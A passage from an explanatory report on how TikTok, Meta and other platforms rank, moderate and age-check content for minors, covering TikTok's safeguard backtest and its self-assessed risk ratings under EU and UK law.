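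Engineers call this kind of experiment a backtest, meaning that a randomly chosen control group keeps the old version. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok's executives on 19 August 2026 that the company had not disclosed the control group when it announced the safeguard, and that the group included minors (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026).

The senators relied on Bloomberg's reporting, so their letter doesn't independently confirm it. Bloomberg relied on a confidential 14-page review that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. The review was under a court seal when Bloomberg reported on it. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that the review explained the decision to withhold the safeguard as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected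 the number of people using the app each day.

TikTok's staff wrote the review after Bloomberg asked about a 16-year-old in New York who had died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's system had randomly placed his account in the control group on 25 January, less than a month before his death. The reviewers examined 7,563 videos from his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as mental-health struggles, suicide awareness or sadness over a breakup but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them. They wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

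The reviewers recommended cutting the control group to less than 1% of users and shortening the test to seven days, from between six months and a year. According to an update in the document, the smaller group still left at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard.

TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine way to check whether safety changes worked as intended, and that it had since refined how it runs such tests. It also said it invests heavily in removing content that violates its guidelines, but those removals don't cover the 73% of videos that broke no rule. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that this control group was much too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and suicide videos. TikTok did not respond directly to those criticisms, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million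 US users “by design”*.

In 2023, members of Congress asked TikTok to list every case in which testing its algorithm had harmed users. TikTok replied that its guidelines also apply to content shown during tests, but it didn't mention the backtest. In their letter, Blackburn and Blumenthal asked 13 questions, including how many minors were in the control group and what the test had found, and gave TikTok until 1 September 2026 to answer. Four days after that deadline, a Greek news report, Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), described the review as a document TikTok had not wanted the two senators to see.

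### What the test shows about cause

TikTok needed a control group to learn whether the safeguard worked, and the senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice. The group's size is harder to justify on safety grounds. If, hypothetically, 60% of users open the app on a given day, TikTok could detect a change in that share of about 0.04 percentage points with a control group of 15 million, or about 0.11 points with a group of 1.5 million. Measuring what feeds contain takes far fewer people. Even if only one user in 1,000 fell into a rabbit hole, a control group of 150,000 would include about 150 of them. A group of 15 million therefore makes more sense for detecting tiny changes in daily use, which fits the review's explanation.

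The test also doesn't show that TikTok rejected a protection to preserve growth, since most users received the safeguard. Neither Bloomberg nor the senators report whether the safeguard reduced harmful clusters or made people open the app less.

The case can't show what would have happened to the boy if the safeguard had been on. He had searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, and TikTok's reviewers thought those searches had probably prompted the recommendations. The safeguard might have reduced the number of such videos in his feed, but the size of the reduction would depend on how well it worked. A record of what someone watched also can't prove why that person died. TikTok's data could support a stronger conclusion about users in general because the company assigned people to the two groups at random, so any systematic difference in what the groups were shown would be due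 to the safeguard.

The review does help separate ranking from moderation. Videos that broke no rule outnumbered violating ones by more than seven to one, so removing every violation would still have left the feed dominated by sad themes. Ranking and the boy's own behaviour are the most likely explanations for that concentration. However, the 73% covers a broad category, and the published accounts don't give a comparable figure for other teenagers.

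### Growth and safety in company documents

Other documents from US lawsuits show that TikTok weighed safety measures against growth or publicity. Much of this material became public in October 2024, when state officials sued TikTok after 14 attorneys general had investigated it for more than two years (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*).

TikTok tested a tool that let teenagers limit their time on the app. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of just over 1%, according to a document reported in OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). A project manager wrote that the goal was to improve public trust through media coverage and added, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The states' complaint alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue.

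Publicity also affected when TikTok released a feature that lets users reset their feeds. While preparing for Bloomberg's 2023 article about the 16-year-old, TikTok's communications staff hoped to speed up the release to "show progress ahead of the story". The timing suggests that outside pressure can lead a company to prioritize a safety measure, which may still help users even if it is released for publicity.

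Some TikTok employees pushed for stronger protection. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) quotes an executive who had spent months arguing with "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough". The warnings McQue describes were about minors in paid sexual content and loopholes in age restrictions and parental controls, so they are evidence about TikTok's priorities but not about how it ranks posts.

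Lawyers suing a company select the documents that help their case, and one manager's message doesn't establish company policy. The documents are more convincing where they include measurements, such as the time-limit test, or give the reason for a decision, as the review of the backtest does. They support the narrower claim that TikTok sometimes judged safety measures partly by their effect on growth or publicity. They don't show how often it did so, or how much harm minors suffered as a result.

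### What people choose when asked

Several experiments suggest that ranking posts by engagement gives a different feed from ranking them by stated preference. The two feeds would be similar if people engaged mainly with posts they wanted to see.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), researchers asked Twitter users about roughly 20 tweets each. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then built a simulated timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's engagement-based timeline, the simulated one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in what the tweets expressed and in how readers said they felt. But the simulated timeline only reordered tweets users had already rated, so the study can't show how people would feel after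 weeks with such a feed.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. These feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds did. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order.

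A study of 715 X users compared their stated values with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers say this happens because people often reply to posts that anger them, and X's system treats the reply as interest.

None of these studies focused on minors or short-video apps, and most concern news, politics or values. They show that engagement can be a poor measure of what people want, but lingering on a sad video may have different causes from replying to an infuriating one. Asking teenagers for their preferences might not protect those at greatest risk. When the Molly Rose Foundation's researchers told Instagram and TikTok that they were interested in posts about suicide or despair, the apps responded that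 they would show more such posts, and a distressed teenager might express the same interest.

Platforms already use some stated preferences. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists the predictions used to rank Reels, including how likely a user is to click "Interested" if asked. A company could therefore give such answers more weight without building a new system, and could ignore a minor's "Interested" response to themes such as self-harm.

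### The case for the companies

What users see also depends on what they search for, which accounts they follow and when they stop watching. A recommender system that ignored these choices would be of little use to a teenager who loves chess. Recommender systems are also worse at predicting what users will engage with than people often assume. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and slightly more than 5% on TikTok.

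The argument from choice explains how a feed becomes narrow better than why it stays narrow. In the study by Jamie and colleagues, accounts that lingered on mental-health videos were shown more harmful posts, but only because TikTok's system responded to the lingering. A company can let ten extra seconds on a football video lead to more football without applying the same rule to videos about hopelessness. The argument is also weaker when the user is 13, because companies and legislators already accept that children need protection from some of their own choices.

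A second defence is that companies lose money by recommending harmful content because it repels advertisers. That gives them a reason to remove explicit self-harm or hate, but a weaker reason to limit sad videos, which may not bother advertisers. A platform can also keep adverts away from upsetting posts while still showing those posts to teenagers. X's description of its code, for example, includes a system that accounts for sensitive content when placing adverts in the feed.

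Even where safety and profit conflict, knowing a platform's motive isn't enough to fix its feed. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson argues that business models drive feed design and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer.

### Would dispersion work?

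A dispersion rule applies after the software has scored the posts. The software works down the ranking and skips any post whose theme has already reached a limit. With a limit of one post in ten, a teenager who watches 200 videos a day would see at most 20 about hopelessness, whether the formula scored them at 2.45 or 3.95. This fixed limit is the rule's main advantage over a penalty, which longer watching can overcome.

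Platforms already vary feeds by creator and topic, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, because otherwise one or a few creators could fill them. Recognizing sensitive themes and deciding how to group them is harder. If sadness, grief, loneliness and hopelessness each had a separate limit of one post in ten, together they could still fill 40% of a feed. A combined limit would prevent that, but it would also restrict a larger number of supportive posts.

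The evidence on TikTok's safeguard is discouraging. Bloomberg reported that in 2021, before TikTok introduced it, an automated Wall Street Journal account that engaged with posts about depression was receiving 93% sad content within about 36 minutes. The Molly Rose Foundation's figure for TikTok in 2025 was 96%, although the accounts and definitions differed.

TikTok might have switched the safeguard off for the foundation's account as part of another test. A test like that is unlikely to explain Amnesty International's French results, because they came from three hand-operated accounts. If TikTok had withheld the safeguard from a random 10% of French users, the chance that all three accounts were among them would have been one in 1,000. More likely, the limit was weak, missed many of the videos or did not operate in France. TikTok could settle this by publishing how often users in each group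 of its backtest received long runs of sad videos, with separate figures for minors.

### Feeds without personalization

A platform could also stop using a minor's behaviour to choose posts and instead show the same popular videos to everyone of the same age in the same country. A teenager's distress would then no longer affect what appears next. In the earlier invented example, the account that paused on harmful videos would have stayed near its initial 2% instead of reaching 20%.

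Turning off personalization would do little about harmful posts that everyone receives. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, about a quarter of the posts shown to 13-year-olds' accounts that only scrolled were harmful under a broad definition. Popular posts can also be harmful, as the Molly Rose Foundation's TikTok sample showed. And a teenager recovering from an eating disorder could no longer steer the feed away from diet videos by skipping them.

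A chronological feed of followed accounts would remove most posts from strangers. Instagram offers one under "Following", according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. But a teenager who follows accounts about self-harm would see everything those accounts post, with no ranking penalty to push it down. Creators who post constantly would take up more of the feed, and new users, who follow nobody, would see very little.

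The platforms' experiments also found that people spend less time on chronological feeds. That is a serious loss for a company, but it may benefit a 13-year-old, unless the time goes to another app with a more engaging feed. The experiments can't show whether that happens, because they measured only activity on the platform that ran them.

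## Why do moderation and age checks miss what the rules forbid?

Changing how a feed ranks posts can limit how many similar posts a teenager sees, but it can't keep out a forbidden post that the platform hasn't recognized. Software misses some forbidden posts, and human moderators may not see one until thousands of users have. The extra rules for minors also don't protect a child whose account lists an adult's age.

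### From upload to feed

The software that screens TikTok videos before publication is most reliable at catching a video that encourages self-harm when it resembles others that moderators have already labelled. Users who want to avoid detection change their spelling or adopt new expressions, which the software can learn only after people have started using them. Some videos contain no words, just an image or a piece of music whose meaning regular viewers understand. According to internal documents that Allyn and colleagues reported in 2024, TikTok's first automated check typically looked for pornographic, violent or political content, which a quiet video about self-harm may not resemble.

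The company must also set a threshold for how confident the software has to be before it removes a video by itself. Suppose 500 of 100,000 uploads break the rules (these numbers are invented). With a low threshold, the software catches 475 of them but also removes 995 harmless videos, so about two-thirds of its removals are mistakes. With a higher threshold, it catches 350 and removes 30 harmless videos. That makes 92% of its removals correct, but it misses 150 violations instead of 25.

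Instagram's actual figure for the first half of 2026 was also about 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. This figure, which Meta calls enforcement precision, measures how often Meta was right to act. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* says the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. That helps people whose recovery stories Meta would otherwise have removed. But unless the software improves, fewer wrongful removals usually mean more missed violations, and enforcement precision doesn't show how many violations Meta missed.

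Human moderators may check doubtful cases, but in the documents that Allyn and colleagues describe, they joined the later rounds of review only after a video had reached a certain number of views. TikTok's own studies found self-harm videos with more than 75,000 views that the company had not yet identified and removed. Checking popular videos first is a sensible use of limited staff, but it works poorly for a personalized feed, because a hundred videos with 5,000 views each get as many views in total as one video with 500,000, and all hundred may stay below the threshold for human review.

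Moderators must also decide whether a video that adults may watch is suitable for minors. According to the same documents, the later rounds often failed to account for age-specific rules. Even a careful moderator gives a video one label for all teenagers, although a recovery story that encourages one viewer may upset another. The recommender system might be able to distinguish between those viewers by their viewing history.

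If the video reaches a feed, viewers can report it. The South African news site IT-Online says that in the first quarter of 2026, TikTok found 99.6% of the videos it removed in South Africa before anyone reported them. The figure could be that high even if the software missed many videos, as long as viewers rarely reported them. Meta's estimate that fewer than 1% of people report a harmful experience suggests that they rarely do.

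Removal can also come late. In the same quarter, TikTok removed 96.3% of the violating videos it found in Kenya within 24 hours, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Over 884,000 Kenyan TikTok videos removed in three months over violations*. In Nepal it removed 86.5% within 24 hours, according to B360's *TikTok removes 1,961,698 videos in Nepal for Community Guidelines violations* (2026), so about 260,000 videos there stayed up for more than a day. The Himalayan Times reported that Nepal's rate had been 98.4% in the second quarter of 2025.

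Slower removal in Nepal might mean that TikTok moderates smaller languages less well, but it could also reflect a different mix of videos or a review of old posts. The earlier finding that TikTok blocked an English search but not its Italian equivalent is more direct evidence that it treats languages unevenly, although it concerns search rather than removal.

### What TikTok's own documents say

Allyn and colleagues obtained the internal documents through a mistake. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a lawsuit against TikTok with faulty redactions, and a local radio station recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it. TikTok used the word "leakage" for violating content that it failed to remove. The documents gave these rates:

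| Type of violating content | Share not removed |
|---|---|
| Leading minors off the platform | 30.36% |
| Sexual solicitation of minors | 33.33% |
| Normalization of paedophilia | 35.71% |
| Physical abuse of minors | 39.13% |
| Glorification of sexual assault of minors | 50% |
| Fetishizing minors | 100% |

These rates are alarming, but they don't cover suicide, eating disorders, drugs or hate. They may also come from small samples, since 9 misses in 23 would give 39.13% and 5 in 14 would give 35.71%. TikTok said the complaint used misleading quotations and outdated documents. Even so, the rates cover some of the violations that a platform has most reason to catch.

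According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the complaint also cites an internal message calling TikTok's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because "these metrics do not account for the content that we miss". The 99.6% figure has the same problem.

Some apparent misses were deliberate. Allyn and colleagues report that TikTok's internal policies "allowed" some content on disordered eating, drug use and violence that its public guidelines prohibited. TikTok often left these videos on the app but kept them out of recommendations or ranked them lower. So a moderator could follow the internal policy and leave up a video that parents had been told was banned. TikTok has rewritten its guidelines since then, so this may no longer be true.

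### How a low average can hide a bad feed

Companies report very little violating content, while auditors describe feeds full of harm, and both can be right. Suppose that 0.5% of the videos a feed could choose from break a rule, that all of them concern one theme, and that moderation catches 95% of them. The rest make up 0.025% of videos, or one in 4,000. A child who watches 200 videos a day would see one about every 20 days.

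If the child lingers on the theme and the feed shows 40 times as much of it, violations rise to 1% of posts, or two a day, even though moderation works as well as before. The table adds a case in which moderation misses a third of violations, roughly in line with several of TikTok's leaked rates. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Moderation and feed | Violating share of posts shown | At 200 posts a day |
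|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, ordinary feed | 0.025% | One every 20 days |
| Misses 5%, theme concentrated fortyfold | 1% | 2 a day |
| Misses a third, ordinary feed | 0.17% | One every 3 days |
| Misses a third, theme concentrated fortyfold | 6.7% | 13 a day |

The last row is close to what the Molly Rose Foundation found on its long-trained accounts, where 8% of posts promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm. But the example treats all violations as one theme, which raises the figure. If self-harm made up only a tenth of violations, the last row would fall to 0.67%. To reach 8%, the feed would then have to concentrate self-harm posts far more, or moderation would have to miss a larger share of them than of other violations.

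Fortyfold concentration is also a strong assumption. In Amnesty International's 2023 test, accounts that showed an interest in mental health received roughly ten times as many potentially harmful videos as the control group. With tenfold concentration and 95% detection, a child would see a violation every two days.

Such feeds would barely change the average across all users. If 1% of users had the fortyfold feed and everyone else had the ordinary one, violations would rise from 0.025% to about 0.035% of all posts shown. On a platform with 10 million young users, that 1% would be 100,000 people.

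The companies' latest figures are higher than the example's starting point. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. For violent and graphic content on Instagram, prevalence was 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.09–0.10% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the rise to events in the news. If that rate applied to a child who saw 200 posts a day, the child would see about two violating posts a week from this category alone.

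YouTube similarly estimates the share of views that go to violating videos by having reviewers judge a sample of views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The share was 0.16–0.18% when YouTube (2021) first published it, but that figure is too old to describe YouTube now. TikTok mainly reports how many videos it removes, how quickly it removes them, and how many it restores, according to Kieran Maynard's *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. None of these TikTok figures measures the share of views that went to violating videos.

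Prevalence is a better measure than removals because it includes violations the platform missed until reviewers checked the sample. But it depends on the reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because Meta had improved reviewers' training and procedures. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI misses some of the same violations as the software that removes posts, neither the removals nor the estimate will include them.

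Averages that combine adults and children also can't show what minors see, and prevalence leaves out borderline content. For instance, most of the body-image posts in Meta's internal study broke no rule, so they would not have counted toward prevalence.

Forbidden content can make up a small share of views and still reach a large share of children. In a 2021 Meta survey, 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images that they didn't want to see, according to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a deposition that such surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that users sent most of the explicit images in private messages. The 19% therefore can't be compared directly with the prevalence of nudity, but it describes children's experience, which prevalence isn't designed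 to measure.

### More automation and fewer moderators

TikTok has moved quickly towards automated removal. The table combines TikTok's quarterly figures reported by IT-Online, The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Share of uploads removed | Removed videos later reinstated |
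|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| October–December 2025 | 175 million | 87% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 184 million | 97% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Between the last two rows, the number of videos that TikTok removed by means other than automation fell from about 23 million to 6 million. In the second quarter of 2026, automation accounted for more than 97% of removals, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Like TikTok's other removal figures, this is a share of what the company removed, so it would reach 100% if TikTok dismissed every moderator, however much the software missed.

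The reinstatement rate barely changed as automation grew, which suggests that the software wasn't making many more wrongful removals. No equivalent measure shows whether it missed more violations. TikTok removed a smaller share of uploads in 2026 than in mid-2025, but this could mean either that users posted fewer violations or that TikTok caught fewer.

TikTok has also cut moderation staff. In August 2025, it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, Elton reports. In July 2026, it cut its trust and safety team, which handles moderation, for the second year running (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). TikTok described this as a reorganization around fewer hubs and did not attribute it to AI. In Dublin, it planned a net loss of about 300 jobs after creating 320 new ones (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy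 agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). It also laid off 250 employees, including moderators, when it closed its Nashville office (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes cuts at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain as the companies rely more on AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

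Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software lets through. This probably matters most for ambiguous posts, new expressions and smaller languages. But human moderators also make mistakes and work slowly, and better software could plausibly catch more than they did. Nobody outside TikTok has measured whether minors' feeds became worse after the cuts. TikTok could find out by having people review comparable random samples of views before and after each change.

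### Children whom platforms treat as adults

The auditors' test accounts mostly gave a minor's age, so errors about age can't explain what platforms showed those accounts. Many real children have less protection than the test accounts did, because platforms rely mainly on the age users enter at sign-up, as Eltaher and colleagues point out.

In Britain, Ofcom (2026) found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 use at least one of five services with a minimum age of 13: 63% use YouTube, 45% TikTok, 32% Snapchat, 27% Facebook and 24% Instagram. Ofcom couldn't tell how many of the children on YouTube had supervised accounts, which are allowed, so the 84% may overstate rule-breaking, but supervised YouTube accounts don't explain the 45% on TikTok.

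A false birth date can affect a child's account for years. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13, the restrictions for minors end three years early, when the child is 15 and the account lists an age of 18. A child who claims to be 18 never gets these restrictions.

Suppose a platform's filter removes 90% of adult-only posts from the feeds of accounts registered to minors, but a fifth of minors have accounts registered to adults (again, these numbers are invented). Those minors would receive 71% of all the adult-only posts shown to minors. Improving the filter to 99% would cut the total by about a quarter, while finding and correcting half of the false ages would cut it by about a third.

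TikTok deleted 25.9 million accounts that it judged to belong to underage users in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Himalayan Times, but that figure doesn't show how many remain. The documents in the Kentucky case also show that TikTok told moderators not to act on reports of underage users unless the account itself identified the user as under 13. Under that instruction, a child who lied about their age when signing up and never mentioned it on their account would have kept the account even if someone reported it.

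Ofcom says none of the services with a minimum age of 13 convinced it that they enforce the limit effectively. British online safety law doesn't explicitly require them to use robust checks to keep younger children out. According to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*, any enforcement would for now have to come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, under data-protection law.

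### Inferring age from behaviour

Some platforms try to catch false birth dates by inferring age from what users do. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined four social media services that use this method first. After users state an age, software keeps estimating their real age from activity and account details. If the estimate is uncertain, or the user tries to open age-restricted content, the service may ask for stronger evidence, such as a face scan, photo ID or a credit card.

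To test the method, Ofcom compared the number of users to whom each service applied its child protections with its own estimate of how many children used the service. In some cases, the services' numbers were consistently lower, which suggests that they had failed to detect many children. Part of the difference may arise because Ofcom included people who weren't logged in, while the services generally counted only accounts. Two of the four services said they hide harmful content from anyone who is logged out. The comparison therefore can't establish how many children the services missed.

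In July 2026, Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) expressed "serious doubts" about some of these systems. Ofcom told companies to switch to stronger methods or prove that their own systems work. It also cited possible failures of such systems as one of the grounds for its investigation into TikTok.

A service can't infer a child's age from behaviour until the child has used it for some time, and better software wouldn't change that. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) therefore rules out inference as a way to enforce a minimum age. Inference could still help decide what an existing user sees, provided the service treats everyone as a child until it has good evidence that they are an adult. Ofcom says services using inference must do this even for users who claim to be over 18.

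Stronger methods make mistakes too. Face scans only estimate age, so a 16-year-old may pass as 18. Services can reduce these errors by setting a "challenge age" above the real limit and requiring other evidence from anyone who appears younger than that. Ofcom analysed the checks on five social media services, and four used face scans without a challenge age.

Children can also evade checks. Only 5% told Ofcom that they had done so, although 16% thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Children may be reluctant to admit breaking the rules, so the true figure could be higher than 5%. In the previous six months, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN, which can make a British user appear to be in another country. People also use VPNs for other reasons, so that figure isn't an estimate of evasion.

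### The privacy objections

A platform can't identify children reliably without checking people who turn out to be adults. This objection became more pressing in 2026, when the British government announced a ban on social media for under-16s. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October, considers how platforms could enforce the ban. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* reports that Ofcom identified four suitable methods: face scans, photo ID, digital ID and banking checks. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) notes that many adults would have to verify their ages too.

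Opponents call age checks surveillance. Mysterium VPN argues that the government is building surveillance infrastructure while leaving the platforms' business models untouched. The company has a commercial interest because it sells a way around the checks, but the worry doesn't depend on who raises it. A record linking a passport or a face to a social media account could expose someone who posts anonymously about abuse, sexuality or their employer. A thief could also use the record for fraud, and victims can't change their faces after a leak.

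Age checks can shut out people who are old enough. About 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on a VPN review site. All four methods Ofcom named use photo ID as either the main evidence or the fallback, so a teenager without ID may have no other way to prove their age if a face scan misjudges it. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom to avoid excluding people without these documents and to protect users' privacy.

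Some of the privacy risk depends on how the age check is designed. An outside company can check a document, tell the platform only that the user is over 16, and delete the image. The platform never learns the user's name, but the user has to trust the outside company to delete the data. Ofcom found that outside companies already carry out most of the extra checks that services offer when age inference is inconclusive.

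Inferring age from behaviour requires platforms to continuously analyse what every user does, including children. Platforms that use this method say it is more proportionate because most users never have to show a document. The ICO accepts this profiling as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, if the platform can show that it is necessary and that it works. It does not accept profiling as a way to make up for a weak or missing check.

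A less intrusive option for posts restricted to adults is to give every unverified user the feed designed for minors. Only adults who wanted the restricted posts would have to prove their age, and a child would gain nothing by lying about a birth date. This would inconvenience adults and might reduce how much they use the app, so companies have a reason to resist it. It also wouldn't keep a 10-year-old off a service meant for teenagers.

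## What do the companies' own risk assessments say, and do regulators accept them?

European and British law also require platforms to assess the risks their services pose to minors, and how much moderation, age checks and changes to ranking reduce those risks. The assessments companies have published in the EU list many safety measures but give little evidence that these reduce harmful content in minors' feeds. Ofcom has made several companies revise their assessments, and the European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta assessed important risks inadequately.

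### How a company rates its own risks

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess four kinds of systemic risk every year: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, and harm to public health and minors. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which covers YouTube and four other services, describes a method with six steps:

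1. Google wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm. It assessed YouTube against 39 of them.
2. It identified what could cause each harm and what information it needed to judge the risk.
3. It estimated how severe and how probable each harm would be if Google did nothing to prevent it. Together these give the inherent risk.
4. It reviewed its policies, product features and enforcement, and estimated the residual risk that remains after them.
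5. It compiled a list of its most relevant safety measures, which the law calls mitigations.
6. It reported the results to the Commission and later published them without the confidential parts.

Google says it designed this method itself, "absent regulatory guidance". The law also gives companies a wide choice of mitigations, which can include changes to a platform's design, recommender system, default settings, policies or enforcement (Chapman and Steinberg, *Measuring Risk*, 2026). A company can therefore list a parental control that few families use alongside a change to every minor's feed.

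The most important judgement is how much the mitigations help. Suppose a company scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them (an invented scale). A harm that scores 4 on both has an inherent risk of 16. If the company believes its safeguards cut the probability to 2, the residual risk is 8, but if they only cut it to 3, the residual risk is 12. Nobody can check the inherent risk against real feeds because, as Google points out, it launches its services with safeguards already in place. But the residual risk describes the platform as it is, so a company could test it by measuring what minors are shown.

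British companies had three months to complete their first children's risk assessments after Ofcom published its children's safety codes on 24 April 2025. Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* explains that they must also keep a written record of how they did the assessment, what they found and how they keep it under review. They rate each type of harm, for example as high, medium or low risk. A low rating can save a company work, because Ofcom's codes recommend more measures for services with a medium or high risk.

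The public has seen much less of the British assessments than of the European ones. Ofcom (2026) said in April that some of the most widely used social media services would probably have to publish summaries later that year.

### What the European reports contain

Each company categorizes risks differently, so it is hard to compare how they rate suicide, eating disorder, drug or hate content. Chapman and Steinberg describe eight risk areas and 22 "problem areas" in Meta's 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram, including harmful content, bullying and restricted goods. Meta treats mental wellbeing as an issue that runs through several of them. The problem areas match how Meta organizes its teams, but Chapman and Steinberg say the reports don't clearly connect product design to the risks.

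TikTok sorts risks into four broad groups, one of which covers youth safety and online engagement. Snap also uses four groups, according to *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026). Snap places mental health, body dissatisfaction and dangerous challenges under users' wellbeing, and children's rights under fundamental rights.

The table gives TikTok's and YouTube's ratings for categories relevant to this report. TikTok's ratings come from *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), which analyzes the company's 2025 assessment. YouTube's ratings come from Google's report.

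| Platform and risk | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: online engagement, which includes repeated exposure to similar content, long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges | Medium-High | Medium |
| YouTube: illegal content, including illegal hate speech | Among the most critical risks | Low |
| YouTube: public health; harassment and bullying | Important | Elevated |
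| YouTube: minors' rights | Notable | Significantly lower, except for problematic internet use, which remains elevated |

These categories are too broad to show how safe a feed is for a particular child. TikTok's single rating for online engagement covers both adults and minors, and content as different as a dangerous stunt and a long run of sad videos. A Medium rating could mean that all of these risks are moderate, or that some are low and others high. TikTok also defines "Younger Users" by declared age, so its discussion of minors leaves out children who gave an adult's age.

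TikTok's evidence for lowering the rating from Medium-High to Medium has a more basic flaw. Isola reports that it consists partly of figures on videos removed for breaking the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion, TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes, applies to videos that break no rule. As Isola points out, removal figures can't show whether a user still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

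TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates either, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It gives little detail on how often its recommender system follows one sad video with another, or on whether the videos become more extreme. It reports how many people use the tools that users operate themselves, but not what effect those tools have.

YouTube's evidence includes the violative view rate, its version of the prevalence estimates described earlier. The rate combines all ages and leaves out permitted videos. Google also says YouTube limits how often certain videos, including those showing idealized bodies, follow one another. This safeguard addresses borderline content directly, but Chapman and Steinberg found no data in the report on how well YouTube's recommendation safeguards work.

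They concluded that none of the four companies had given the figures readers would need to judge whether its mitigations work. For this report, the most useful figure would be the share of harmful posts in minors' feeds with and without a safeguard.

### Data the companies left out

The companies have measured much more than they publish. Chapman and Steinberg compared the European reports with internal documents from US lawsuits and found that often fewer than 2% of minors used Meta's and TikTok's screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder. TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. The time-limit tool described earlier cut average use by just over 1%, well within that limit.

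The contrast is sharpest for Family Center, Snap's parental controls. Snap mentions them more than 40 times in its risk assessment, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman and Steinberg work. The lawsuits suggest that fewer than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users were enrolled. An internal discussion described the initial goal of Family Center as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

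The 0.33% figure is uncertain. It comes from a filing by the plaintiffs suing Snap, which gives no date for the figure, and the original document is still under court seal. Enrolment may also have grown since the figure was recorded. Snap could settle this by publishing the current number.

Most of these documents cover time spent on the apps and parental supervision, so they contain little about harmful content. Meta's internal study of eating-disorder-adjacent content is better evidence that a company can measure what teenagers see. Companies could include the same measurement in their risk assessments every year.

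A company that volunteers such results could give the regulator evidence for a fine. Slaughter and May's *DSA client briefing*, written by a law firm for its business clients, describes the European duties as relying on "self-incrimination", because companies must explain why their platforms are dangerous and the Commission then decides whether they have done enough. The risk of a fine may explain why the reports are vague, but it doesn't excuse them, since the duty would be pointless if companies could leave out whatever made them look bad.

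### What the auditors check

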